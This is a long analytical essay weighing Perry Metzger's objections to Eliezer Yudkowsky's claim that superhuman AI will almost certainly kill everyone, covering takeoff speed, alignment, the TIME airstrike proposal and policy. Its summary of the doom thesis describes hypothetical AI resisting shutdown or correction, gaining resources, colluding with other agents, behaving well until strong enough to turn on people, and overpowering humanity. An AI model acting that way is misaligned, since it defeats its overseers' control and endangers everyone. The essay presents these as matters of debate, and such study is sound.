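# Perry Metzger's arguments against Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone

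## Before 2023: Yudkowsky's thesis and Metzger's background

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, disputes this and chairs a lobbying group whose members expect AI to change the world for the better. In the 1990s, both men belonged to a futurist internet mailing list that Metzger had started, where Yudkowsky, at nineteen, said he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible.

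### The doom thesis

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky's doom thesis is that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, because nobody knows how to align it.

Yudkowsky held this view publicly before 2023. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he announced on April Fool's Day 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. Later that year he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he described as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Better-organized versions appeared in 2025, including MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction for newcomers, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky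 and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, which Kraus reviewed. The argument has five steps.

1. People can build superintelligence. MIRI sees no ceiling at the human level: transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting more chips is easier than evolving a bigger skull. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

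2. Training does not reliably produce the intended goals. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals off those numbers. Since the procedure scores only behaviour, a system can pass every test while pursuing something else. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured passing on genes and yielded creatures that crave sugar and fat, cravings that served them well until they invented junk food. Metzger disputes this step.

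3. Most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and resist correction. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings, yet it defends its pieces and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. Any system that completes long tasks in a surprising world needs similar persistence. For almost any goal, a shutdown or a change of goal makes success less likely, and extra money or computing power makes it more likely. An instinct for self-preservation is unnecessary.

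4. A much smarter system would win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares picture "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The system would think faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody can now foresee.

5. The first serious failure allows no second try. Engineers usually learn by failing and fixing the fault. But tests on a system too weak to overpower its makers may not show how a stronger one will behave, so, in MIRI's phrase, people must succeed "on the first critical try". The step is at its most persuasive if there is a fast takeoff: a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months, too quick for people to correct mistakes. Metzger disputes this step as well.

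Metzger's case is spread across posts on X, podcasts and a Substack newsletter, *Diminished Capacity*, so fitting his objections to a numbered list takes some reconstruction. They concern alignment and fast takeoff, which is why steps 2 and 5 are marked. Doubt about fast takeoff also weakens step 4. As Kraus points out, billions of capable AI agents could be working before a full superintelligence appears, and some of them might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, and that they could collude with one another and leave humans out. That reply relies on the claim about training, because if developers can align ordinary agents fairly well, the agents have much less reason to collude.

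The probability of reaching the conclusion by this route is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Five steps at 90 percent each give 59 percent. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively, and five steps reach that figure only if they average about 98 percent each. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, which would require about 99.9 percent per step.

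Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, objected to careless use of this arithmetic, complaining that people count a single doubt several times over. He used a biased coin to explain the mistake. In a version with definite numbers, a coin has an 80 percent chance of being two-headed and is otherwise fair, so any one toss comes up heads with probability 0.9. Cubing 0.9 gives 0.73 for three heads in a row, but the right answer is 0.825, because the doubt is about the coin and should be counted only once.

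The point is sound, so a critic may count against each step only the doubt that remains after granting the earlier ones. Even so, if one step has a 50 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is at most 50 percent. Metzger therefore needs to raise that much doubt about only one step to defeat "almost certainly", though he needs much more to show that there is no serious danger.

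### Metzger's career

Metzger's public work began in computer security. In January 1995, a fellow developer of NetBSD, a free operating system, asked what security at the level of internet packets meant. Packets are the small units in which computers send data across the internet. Metzger (1995) replied in *IP layer security* that every packet, or at least every secure one, would carry encryption, authentication or both. He was then starting a reference implementation of a proposal he had made with two colleagues. He credited one of them, Ran Atkinson, with writing the original documents for a different version of the internet protocol.

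One result was *IP Authentication using Keyed MD5* (Metzger and Simpson, 1995), which describes a scheme where the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender runs the key and the packet through MD5, a function that reduces any data to a short fingerprint, and attaches the fingerprint to the packet. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if the two fingerprints differ. An attacker who alters the packet cannot produce a matching fingerprint without the key. The author page *Perry E. Metzger* at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, lists four such documents between 1995 and 2000, two on authentication and two on encryption.

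He was also a regular on mailing lists where programmers argued about cryptography and politics. In *Swan song*, Metzger (1996) quit the Cypherpunks list after "four or five years", complaining that useful posts were being lost among the noise, and promised a new, much more tightly controlled cryptography list. CryptoCoinsNews later identified him as the owner of the Cryptography mailing list.

In 2011 Metzger co-wrote, with five others, a study of security weaknesses in Project 25, a set of protocols for the two-way radios that American police and federal agents use. Blaze introduced the work to a wider public in *Why (special agent) Johnny (still) Can't Encrypt*. The study won an outstanding paper award at that year's USENIX security symposium, and the programme lists its authors at the University of Pennsylvania (USENIX, 2011).

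Metzger's security experience is relevant to the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares liken alignment to computer security, where a defence has to hold against an intelligent adversary looking for the one case the designer forgot, and Metzger spent years working on such defences. The field has also given him long practice in repair. The 1995 authentication standard is now labelled "historic", as old standards are when engineers move on to better ones. In the fifth step of his argument, Yudkowsky denies that superintelligence will leave room for such repairs. Metzger's experience doesn't make him an authority on how neural networks acquire goals, and a career in security could as easily have made him a pessimist.

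By August 2023 Metzger was running an AI company. The notes to The Dynamist's podcast episode *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023) introduced him as chief executive of a "stealth" startup, one that keeps its product secret, and as founder of Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit in Washington. The group's *About Us* page lists him as chairman of the board and describes its purpose as opposing "the escalating panic around AI". He therefore has a commercial interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check his factual claims but doesn't refute his arguments.

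### The Extropians list

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that hoped technology would remove human limits, including ageing and death. Max More, a British-born philosopher, first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute two years later. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians packed into a Californian apartment, all devoted to boundless growth and impatient with "doomy stuff about finite resources".

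Metzger started their mailing list in 1991. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that Metzger started it and referred readers to the 1991 entry in the institute's history. The Lifeboat Foundation gives the same year. More called Metzger an "incredibly prolific" poster who eventually quit abruptly. His outlook seems to have outlasted his membership, since CryptoCoinsNews quotes him describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist" and a "Molecular Manufacturing Semi-Pro". Someone who describes himself this way is unlikely to reject the doom thesis merely because it sounds like science fiction.

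*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* records that the list's members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney, who later became well known. Yudkowsky had joined by November 1996, when he mentioned his subscription in a letter (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He had left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, DT Next reports, and taught himself computer science. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met him as a teenager, told the same outlet that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person alive smart enough to build human-level AI.

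No exchange between Metzger and Yudkowsky has surfaced from the list, but this may mean little. The surviving archives described in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* begin in 1996, five years after Metzger founded the list, and by 2001 he had been absent from it for some time.

Yudkowsky argued there for nearly the reverse of his current view. His great fear was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and in particular "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the planet. In late 1998 a list member, Billy Brown, quoted him as saying that he wanted to hurry AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists" and that he would trust an AI over any human. Brown was unconvinced. He thought even a simple nanotechnological device would be hugely difficult to design, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also preferred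 a community of rough equals, who could restrain one another, to a single being with unlimited power. Metzger was not part of that conversation, but it shows that a quarter of a century ago, when the feared runaway technology was nanotechnology, list members were already telling Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual and that power should be balanced.

In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo, or that a nanotechnological threat would provoke a nuclear war. He thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI", in which a seed AI, a program able to improve itself, would reach superintelligence before the nanotechnologists got their machines to work. He intended to oversee an open-source project on the scale of Linux to write one. He expected it all to be over "one way or the other" by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and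 2040 as the latest.

When Brown pushed back, Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, gave his reasoning in *Re: Major Technologies*. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, easier to develop in secret and better suited to a first strike. Deterrence would therefore fail, and threatened nuclear powers might attack before it was too late. "So the world will blow up," he wrote. "This is the logical consequence."

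That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how to found and fund an institute. The following year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its aim at first was to bring superintelligence sooner.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind by December 29, 2004, when he wrote in a message that he had earlier been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He explained that relatives had repeatedly told him intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and in arguing against it he had talked himself into the opposite mistake about machines. He now wanted someone to build a "Friendly AI" before someone else hacked together a self-improving one. He thought the friendly kind would be harder to build, and he expected the default result to be a solar system made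 of paperclips. The message already contains the central parts of the doom thesis, though it does not establish the year in which he changed his mind.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

The date he gave in 1999 as his best guess for the end has passed without grey goo or a nuclear war over nanotechnology. His forecast did better on collaborative filtering, software that predicts a person's tastes from the choices of similar people. He called it the next big thing and expected it to put heavy strain on society. He may deserve some credit for that, given how recommendation systems have shaped social media.

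The resemblance between the two predictions is more awkward for Yudkowsky. In both, a technology that does not yet exist is about to arrive, a short chain of plausible steps leads to everyone's death, and ordinary safeguards are hopeless. The first chain seemed to him to follow logically, but it was wrong. That error is a reason for readers who trust a figure such as 99.5 percent because it comes from Yudkowsky to trust it less.

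In Yudkowsky's defence, he was very young, and a critic can always pick the worst lines out of years of messages. He also admitted his largest error openly, which meant giving up the project he had planned his life around. The error doesn't support the optimists' case either. At nineteen he believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out benevolent without anyone designing it to be, and if that was a mistake, alignment is a real problem.

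Yudkowsky's record affects how far to trust him, but the five steps of his argument don't depend on that trust. Whether training instils the intended goals, for instance, depends on how neural networks work. Other people have also reached a similar worry by their own reasoning. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who at one point called a 10 percent chance of human extinction within twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, and in April 2024 put the existential threat above 50 percent. Both estimates are alarming, though well below Yudkowsky's.

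## 2023: the TIME article, a halt enforced by force, and the charge of a cult

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine later that month that six months was far too short. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He called for an indefinite halt and described how governments should enforce it.

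### What Yudkowsky proposed

A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for weeks or months. Yudkowsky wanted every country to stop such runs, including those run by governments and militaries. Governments would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He would have liked to exempt AI that works only on biology and never learns from internet text, but he was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

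Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and said nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

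He didn't expect governments to agree, but in an interview the next day he said it seemed undignified not even to try. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often responded to the danger by asking why anyone would build such a thing. He did not claim that the systems of the day were dangerous, and he thought GPT-5 would more likely than not leave the world intact. He wanted to act early because each new model would become more embedded in the economy and harder to withdraw. He didn't think a few years would be enough to solve alignment. His best hope was to use the extra time for research into making humans more intelligent.

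### The paraphrases and the clarification

Retellings left out much of this. Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, wrote of "the AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". Some readers accused Yudkowsky of wanting a nuclear first strike. He had proposed the threat of an airstrike as part of an agreement that did not yet exist, to deter anyone from building the cluster. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons or attacking anything immediately.

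On February 10, 2023, before the TIME article appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that people who work on alignment never advocate violence. When others challenged this, he explained that by violence he meant "individuals initiating force". He still wanted police officers to exist, accepted in principle that soldiers might have to close a laboratory working on superpathogens, and would support a treaty against large training runs. After the article, he added that a state prepared to bomb a Russian data centre in some extreme case is safer if it announces beforehand exactly what would trigger the attack.

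Yudkowsky's proposal went further than enforcing a treaty, which is how his defenders often summarise it. A treaty binds the states that sign it, but his sentence was about a country outside the agreement, and bombing it would violate the sovereignty of a state that had promised nothing. Governments have rarely threatened or invaded others over nuclear and biological weapons. So the critics are right that he was asking for something extraordinary, even if many of them misreported what it was.

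Metzger has been accused of misreporting too. Users of X can propose Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post if enough other users rate them helpful. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves one from December 25, 2024. Its anonymous writer complained that neither Yudkowsky nor other "Doomers" had ever made the claims Metzger attributed to them, and that Metzger had "a history of misrepresenting Yudkowsky's views". The writer did not specify the claims, and the archive no longer reliably displays the post. One anonymous complaint is not enough to establish whether Metzger was careless, but it is a good reason to check his descriptions of Yudkowsky against Yudkowsky's text.

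Few documents record Metzger's own words about the article or about cults. His most securely dated contribution from 2023 is an episode of The Dynamist released on August 1, four months after the article. He appeared on the 56-minute episode with Jon Askonas, a politics professor at Catholic University who also sits on the board of Alliance for the Future, the lobbying group that Metzger chairs. The episode's notes mention commentators who thought "we may need to bomb data centers". They also list discussion questions, including whether fear of AI came from science fiction or a concerted publicity effort, and how it was affecting the debate over regulation. Other critics published the objections to force and the comparison with a cult, and the lobbying group has put its own position in writing, but these can't be treated as Metzger's own statements.

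### Does the cost of force outweigh the risk?

Vivek Haldar raised this objection in *AI doomers will doom us*, writing that Yudkowsky was willing to "actually doom humanity for real before it's theoretically doomed". Nuclear weapons exist and everyone knows what they do, while superintelligence was a conjecture in 2023. On this view, it is reckless to accept a grave and certain harm to avoid a disputed one.

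The proposal would lead to war, however, only if some country defied the ban, the others carried out their threat, and the fighting spread. A halt would certainly require policing computers, and people would certainly lose whatever larger models would have done for them. The risk of war has to be weighed by its probability, like the risk of extinction on the other side.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt adds a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, which comes to 40 million expected deaths. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills all eight billion people if nobody halts it, and *q* the chance that a halt would prevent this. The expected number of lives saved, to be weighed against those 40 million deaths, is then *p* × *q* × 8 billion.

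| Extinction risk without a halt (*p*) | Chance that the halt prevents it (*q*) | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths from war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 760 million | 40 million | +720 million |
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | 40 million | +40 million |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | 40 million | −32 million |
| 95% | 0.1% | 7.6 million | 40 million | −32.4 million |

The halt breaks even when *p* × *q* reaches 0.5 percent. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty can therefore support the halt even if it will very probably fail, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should support it only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of working. As the last row shows, a critic can also agree that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and still reject the halt as hopeless. Counting future generations would favour the halt, since extinction would prevent them all from being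 born and a war with survivors would not.

The two risks in the calculation also depend on each other. A ban that the United States and China both wanted would be more likely to hold and would seldom need enforcing. A ban that one bloc imposed on a nuclear-armed outsider would be less likely to hold and would need enforcing more often. If imposing it raised the chance of war from 2 to 20 percent, then even with *q* still at 10 percent, the extinction risk would have to be at least 50 percent to justify the halt. The objection to force is therefore weak against a broad agreement but strong against a narrow one, and Yudkowsky's willingness to strike countries outside the agreement makes a narrow one easier to imagine.

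Some opponents of a halt also count the deaths that delaying medicine would cause. If only very advanced AI can defeat ageing, a thirty-year halt might cause between two and four billion deaths. That figure assumes that AI would deliver the cure promptly and that nothing weaker could, and no one has shown either. But even a far smaller number would matter. In the illustration, if the halt had a one-in-ten chance of working, another 40 million deaths from late treatments would raise the threshold from an extinction risk of 5 percent to 10 percent.

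The policing of computers is harder to quantify. In its manifesto, published in the newsletter of its then executive director, Brian Chau, Alliance for the Future compares regulating AI to regulating statistics. The group argues that nearly every company will use AI, so officials would have to supervise the software people download and the formulas they write down. This argument misses what Yudkowsky proposed to control, which was large clusters of GPUs. An inspector can count chips in a warehouse without monitoring what people download or write. The bigger problem for Yudkowsky is that his cap would fall over time. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can do the work that once required large ones, so inspectors would have to police smaller and smaller machines, owned by more and more people. A thirty-year ban might begin with a few dozen buildings and end up much closer to what the group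 fears. Smaller clusters would also be easier to hide, and in 1999 Yudkowsky himself argued that deterrence would fail against nanotechnological weapons partly because they would be easy to develop in secret.

There are some precedents for holding back a technology. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, covered lessons from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the genetic editing of embryos. The essay *On AI Doom* describes how biologists voluntarily suspended work on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, in 1974 and replaced the moratorium with containment rules the following year. This worked with a small profession, a short pause and an attainable condition for ending it, whereas Yudkowsky's halt would have to last for decades and bind rival armies.

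What else governments could do also matters. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers a blogger who accepted the book's account of the danger but rejected its policy demands. The blogger thought that frightened people should compromise and pursue even a 1 percent reduction in risk. *More Reactions* replies that compromise makes sense only if the moderate measures substantially improve the odds, and Yudkowsky thinks they would barely help. Someone who believes that testing and gradual correction could remove most of the danger should prefer them to a halt even at a fairly high value of *p*, because they carry almost no risk of war. The dispute over force therefore depends largely on whether alignment can proceed by trial and error.

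### Cults and the end of the world

Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, which discusses the TIME article, calls Yudkowsky a self-described "genius" with a "cult-like following" in the San Francisco Bay Area. The essay warns that people convinced they are living through an apocalypse might seriously harm others. It places him in the "TESCREAL" movement, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. The E stands for Extropianism, so the label also covers the movement whose mailing list Metzger started, though he has drawn nearly the opposite conclusions about AI from Yudkowsky's.

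Yudkowsky's own history supports the comparison better. He first believed superintelligence would rescue humanity and later that it would destroy it, but the rest of the story stayed much the same, with a total transformation coming soon and a few people understanding it in time. However, he admitted his mistake publicly, which a prophet protecting his doctrine would be unlikely to do.

Alliance for the Future makes a milder comparison, to earlier scares about technology. It calls people who see only the dangers "techno-nihilists" and mentions past opponents of electricity, cars, aeroplanes and vaccines. In its 2025 submission to the US government, it adds that someone always claims that "this time, things are different". The comparison implies that if past alarms were false, this one probably is too.

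*On AI Doom* tests that inference against the record. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and mostly stopped worrying. Experts never took seriously the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The Y2K fault, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits, was real, and fixing it cost an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion. The essay finds only one earlier case in which experts feared for humanity's survival over a long period, the nuclear arms race, and diplomacy did much to limit that danger. The world's survival so far is hardly a reason to leave nuclear weapons unregulated. Few past alarms resembled the one about AI, so their number matters less than it first appears.

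Safety advocates also object that calling them a cult doesn't refute their argument. Whether training instils the intended goals doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it behave like a sect. In *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant says that comparing these ideas to religion is most people's first reaction, and a mistaken one. The participant suspects that this is why Yudkowsky had to "back up" from AI, write a long series of essays on rationality and create a subculture. This account explains the subculture without appealing to religion, but it also implies that Yudkowsky thought people needed retraining in how to think before they could judge his warning, which is just what makes outsiders suspicious.

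The worry has spread well beyond that subculture. Besides Hinton's estimate, *On AI Doom* reports a 25 percent chance of a "really, really bad outcome" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, a 20 percent chance of extinction from Elon Musk, and a median above 10 percent among AI researchers. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, likewise wrote in its summary of a podcast interview with Soares that company heads and "respected independent experts" acknowledge superintelligence to be an existential threat. The figures don't all measure the same thing, since a very bad outcome need not be extinction, but they show that a person can take the danger seriously without belonging to anything like a cult. They give little support to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because all of them are far below it.

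The comparison with a cult can legitimately help in deciding how far to trust people's conclusions without checking their reasoning. If a hundred people became convinced by reading the same essays and talking mostly to one another, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to a hundred. Yudkowsky relied on the same principle in 2004 when he complained about people who count a single doubt several times. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes this more careful approach. It reports an impression, formed by reading old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, that Yudkowsky's record, and to some extent that of the community around him, was worse than expected. It also explains how the examples were chosen, so that readers can judge whether they are representative. To establish more than this, a critic would need evidence about conduct, for instance that the group punishes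 dissent or quietly reinterprets its failed predictions.

### What Metzger's group wants instead

Alliance for the Future promises in its manifesto to address AI's harms by "banning the negative action, not the technology itself". The group holds that fraud and identity theft should be crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. It wants regulation "with a scalpel, not a hammer", and opposes licensing and new agencies, which it sees as ways for established companies to shut out competitors. It also supports open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Besides Metzger and Askonas, its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

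The group's first big fight was over a much milder measure than the one Yudkowsky proposed. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Chau signed the *Open Letter* that asked the governor to veto it. Metzger opposed the bill in his own name, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists him as a computer scientist among the bill's opponents. The governor vetoed it that September. The risk of war cannot explain Metzger's opposition to a state law on safety plans, so his disagreement with the safety movement goes well beyond airstrikes.

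Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information*, submitted on March 14, 2025, contains the group's fullest programme. In it, the group asks the government to protect "permissionless innovation", fund open-source models and override state AI laws. It wants the United States to sign no AI treaties and to withdraw from any that conflict with American policy. It dismisses much of the research on AI safety as "rigged experiments" by a tiny circle, without naming any of the papers. It also recalls that Japan largely shut out Western technology in 1603 and was helpless when American warships arrived in 1853. The story is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but not against a worldwide ban, and it helps to explain why Yudkowsky would allow no exceptions.

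The programme's weakness is that it treats harm from AI as something a person does and can be punished for. The group notes in its submission that governments punish drunk drivers and leave cars legal, but that rule works because there is a driver to punish. The doom thesis is about a system that causes a catastrophe nobody intended, which is closer to a car with faulty brakes, and governments do regulate brakes. Punishment is also useless if no one survives the catastrophe. The group answers that such scenarios lack evidence. If so, this weakness hardly matters, but the whole programme then depends on the technical dispute.

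Alliance for the Future has since taken a softer tone. In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, it supports a temporary federal override of certain state AI laws, as part of a campaign led by Americans for Prosperity. It writes that the question is "not whether AI should be governed, but how". It argues that fifty sets of rules favour large companies that can afford the lawyers, and that Congress needs time to write national rules. Metzger chairs the group's board, but none of this language is his own.

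In July 2026 employees of AI companies also called for a slowdown, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, so he and Metzger's group both reject a halt like the one Yudkowsky wants. But Amodei wants to slow down, while in its 2025 submission the group urged the United States to accelerate.

In the same document, the group accuses companies of using extreme scenarios to bring about regulation that will hold back their competitors. Critics could easily make that charge against a chief executive who asks for a slowdown. Even if the charge were fair, it would concern his motives, not whether the scenarios are realistic.

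## 2023 to 2026: the objections on fast takeoff and alignment, and the evidence since

In April 2023, the month after the TIME article appeared, Metzger (2023) posted a thread on X against "foom", the slang term for a fast takeoff. He wrote that "Eliezer and his acolytes" consider it inevitable that someone will build a human-level AI and that within hours or days it will improve itself to godlike intelligence and consume the world. He made the religious comparison himself when he mocked this as a "Yuddite Orthodox FOOM Event", but nearly all of the thread is about engineering.

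### Recursive self-improvement and its speed

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an explosion would follow. Forethought uses the term "recursive self-improvement" both for cases where people still do almost all the work and for cases where AI does most of it. The process can therefore run for years without a fast takeoff. Its speed depends on how long each generation takes to build the next.

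Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never exceeds 24 months. If every generation takes 12 months, the total has no limit. The table also includes a mixed case, in which the time per generation halves until it reaches a minimum of three months.

| Generations completed | Time halves each generation | Time halves, but never below 3 months | 12 months each |
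|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 21 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 5 | 23.3 months | 27 months | 60 months |
| 10 | just under 24 months | 42 months | 120 months |

If the first generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about 17 hours. Metzger's core objection is that nobody can order, make and install chips in that time. If one necessary step in each generation takes months, an unlimited number of generations can no longer fit into two years.

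Endless generations would not guarantee godlike intelligence either. If the first generation doubles a system's ability, the next adds 50 percent, the next 25 percent and so on, the total gain stays below fivefold. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an article from Alliance for the Future, makes this case in its title. It addresses people who think that even a 0.01 percent chance of near-infinite improvement within weeks is worth worrying about. Yudkowsky's argument is different, since he considers disaster almost certain.

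The speed of takeoff determines how much people can learn along the way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers Yudkowsky's long disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slower rise. A fast takeoff would give little warning, while a slow one would let people test systems slightly below human level, bring in governments, and get some things wrong at first. The essay doesn't call a slow takeoff safe, because political and economic competition would decide most of the outcome and nobody would be in a position to steer it.

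### Metzger's reasons for expecting years

Metzger estimates that the human brain has the equivalent of about 100 trillion weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. He infers that the first human-level AI would need many trillions. In his view, it would occupy the best hardware available and be not much smarter or faster than a person. He then considers how it might improve quickly.

The system could buy more hardware, but in 2023 buyers were already taking everything the factories could make. The machines Metzger had in mind, from the American company Cerebras, cost millions, took months to arrive and drew 20 kilowatts per wafer, so a large order would also require a new data centre. With an unlimited budget, the system might install a few thousand more copies of itself over many months. It could also design better chips, but Metzger thought that even with the full cooperation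 of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, many months of design, testing and fabrication might make them only a few times better.

Metzger considers nanotechnology a real prospect, but thinks it might take years even for a large team of identical AIs. The work needs ultra-high-vacuum chambers, which take time to build and a long time to empty, and every test adds to the delay. He also points out that tens of thousands of people were already looking for better algorithms, and none was having instantaneous insights.

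Besides the limits of computing, manufacturing and experiment, Metzger cites a commercial one. Companies build AI to make money, so much of the hardware would already be in use for reading medical scans, writing device drivers and doing students' homework. A system might take over those machines, but people would notice, and the system would still need something useful to do with them.

Metzger accepts that people can build superintelligence and that recursive self-improvement will get them there, but he denies that this will happen within hours or weeks. He has "no doubt" that over years to decades AIs will become "deeply, deeply, deeply superhuman", because each generation will help to design the next. He still expects progress to be fast by ordinary standards, and even says that historians will see the event as nearly instantaneous.

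Metzger's description of Yudkowsky is fair about speed and less fair about certainty. Yudkowsky has said his central expectation is that the economy will grow about 5 percent a year until everyone abruptly falls over dead. That would be sudden, but expecting it is different from claiming it is inevitable. Other critics read him much as Metzger does. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines foom as a rise from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours.

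### Replies on takeoff

Metzger says he will ignore the machines needed to train the system, which usually have to do far more work than the machines that run it. This omission is the biggest weakness in his hardware argument, because the developer already owns or rents the training machines and can use them to run copies of the system once training ends.

By a rough calculation, the cluster that trains a model could then run thousands of copies of it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Running the model takes about two per weight for each token it produces. A cluster that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce about 300 billion tokens a day. That is enough for some 70,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second, or 7,000 if the chips are only a tenth as efficient at running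 the model as at training it. Metzger expected a few thousand extra copies after many months of purchases, but on these assumptions the developer could have more than that on the first day.

Seventy thousand copies of a roughly human-level researcher could speed up research a great deal without producing a godlike intelligence within days, so this still isn't foom. The copies would be comparable to the workforce that Metzger says was already looking for better algorithms, and they would compete with one another for chips to run experiments on.

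Algorithms are harder for Metzger to dismiss than chips, because a better training method can run on existing machines immediately. He didn't expect a dramatically better one because people hadn't found it yet. Believers in a fast takeoff answer that an AI would have options no human researcher has. They imagine someone as able as the mathematician John von Neumann who could also read his own source code, think at high speed and test changes on copies of himself. A more moderate commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* thought recursive self-improvement would probably happen within a few years, but that people and AI systems would build the first few generations together, taking a few months for each.

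Many defenders of the doom thesis also say it doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. A system could gain its abilities over several years and still act without warning, because it has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to win. The limits Metzger cites on chips and vacuum chambers restrict how fast the system can improve, but not how suddenly it can turn on people afterward.

Even a "slow" takeoff can be quite fast in this debate. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, a worldwide rate that no government has ever had to manage. A takeoff over Metzger's "years to decades" would give people many more chances to discover faults than one over days, but his thread doesn't argue that the deeply superhuman systems at the end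 of such a takeoff would be safe.

### Progress since the thread

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling roughly every seven months.

The tasks are largely software tasks, which makes them relevant to recursive self-improvement, since much AI research consists of writing and optimising code.

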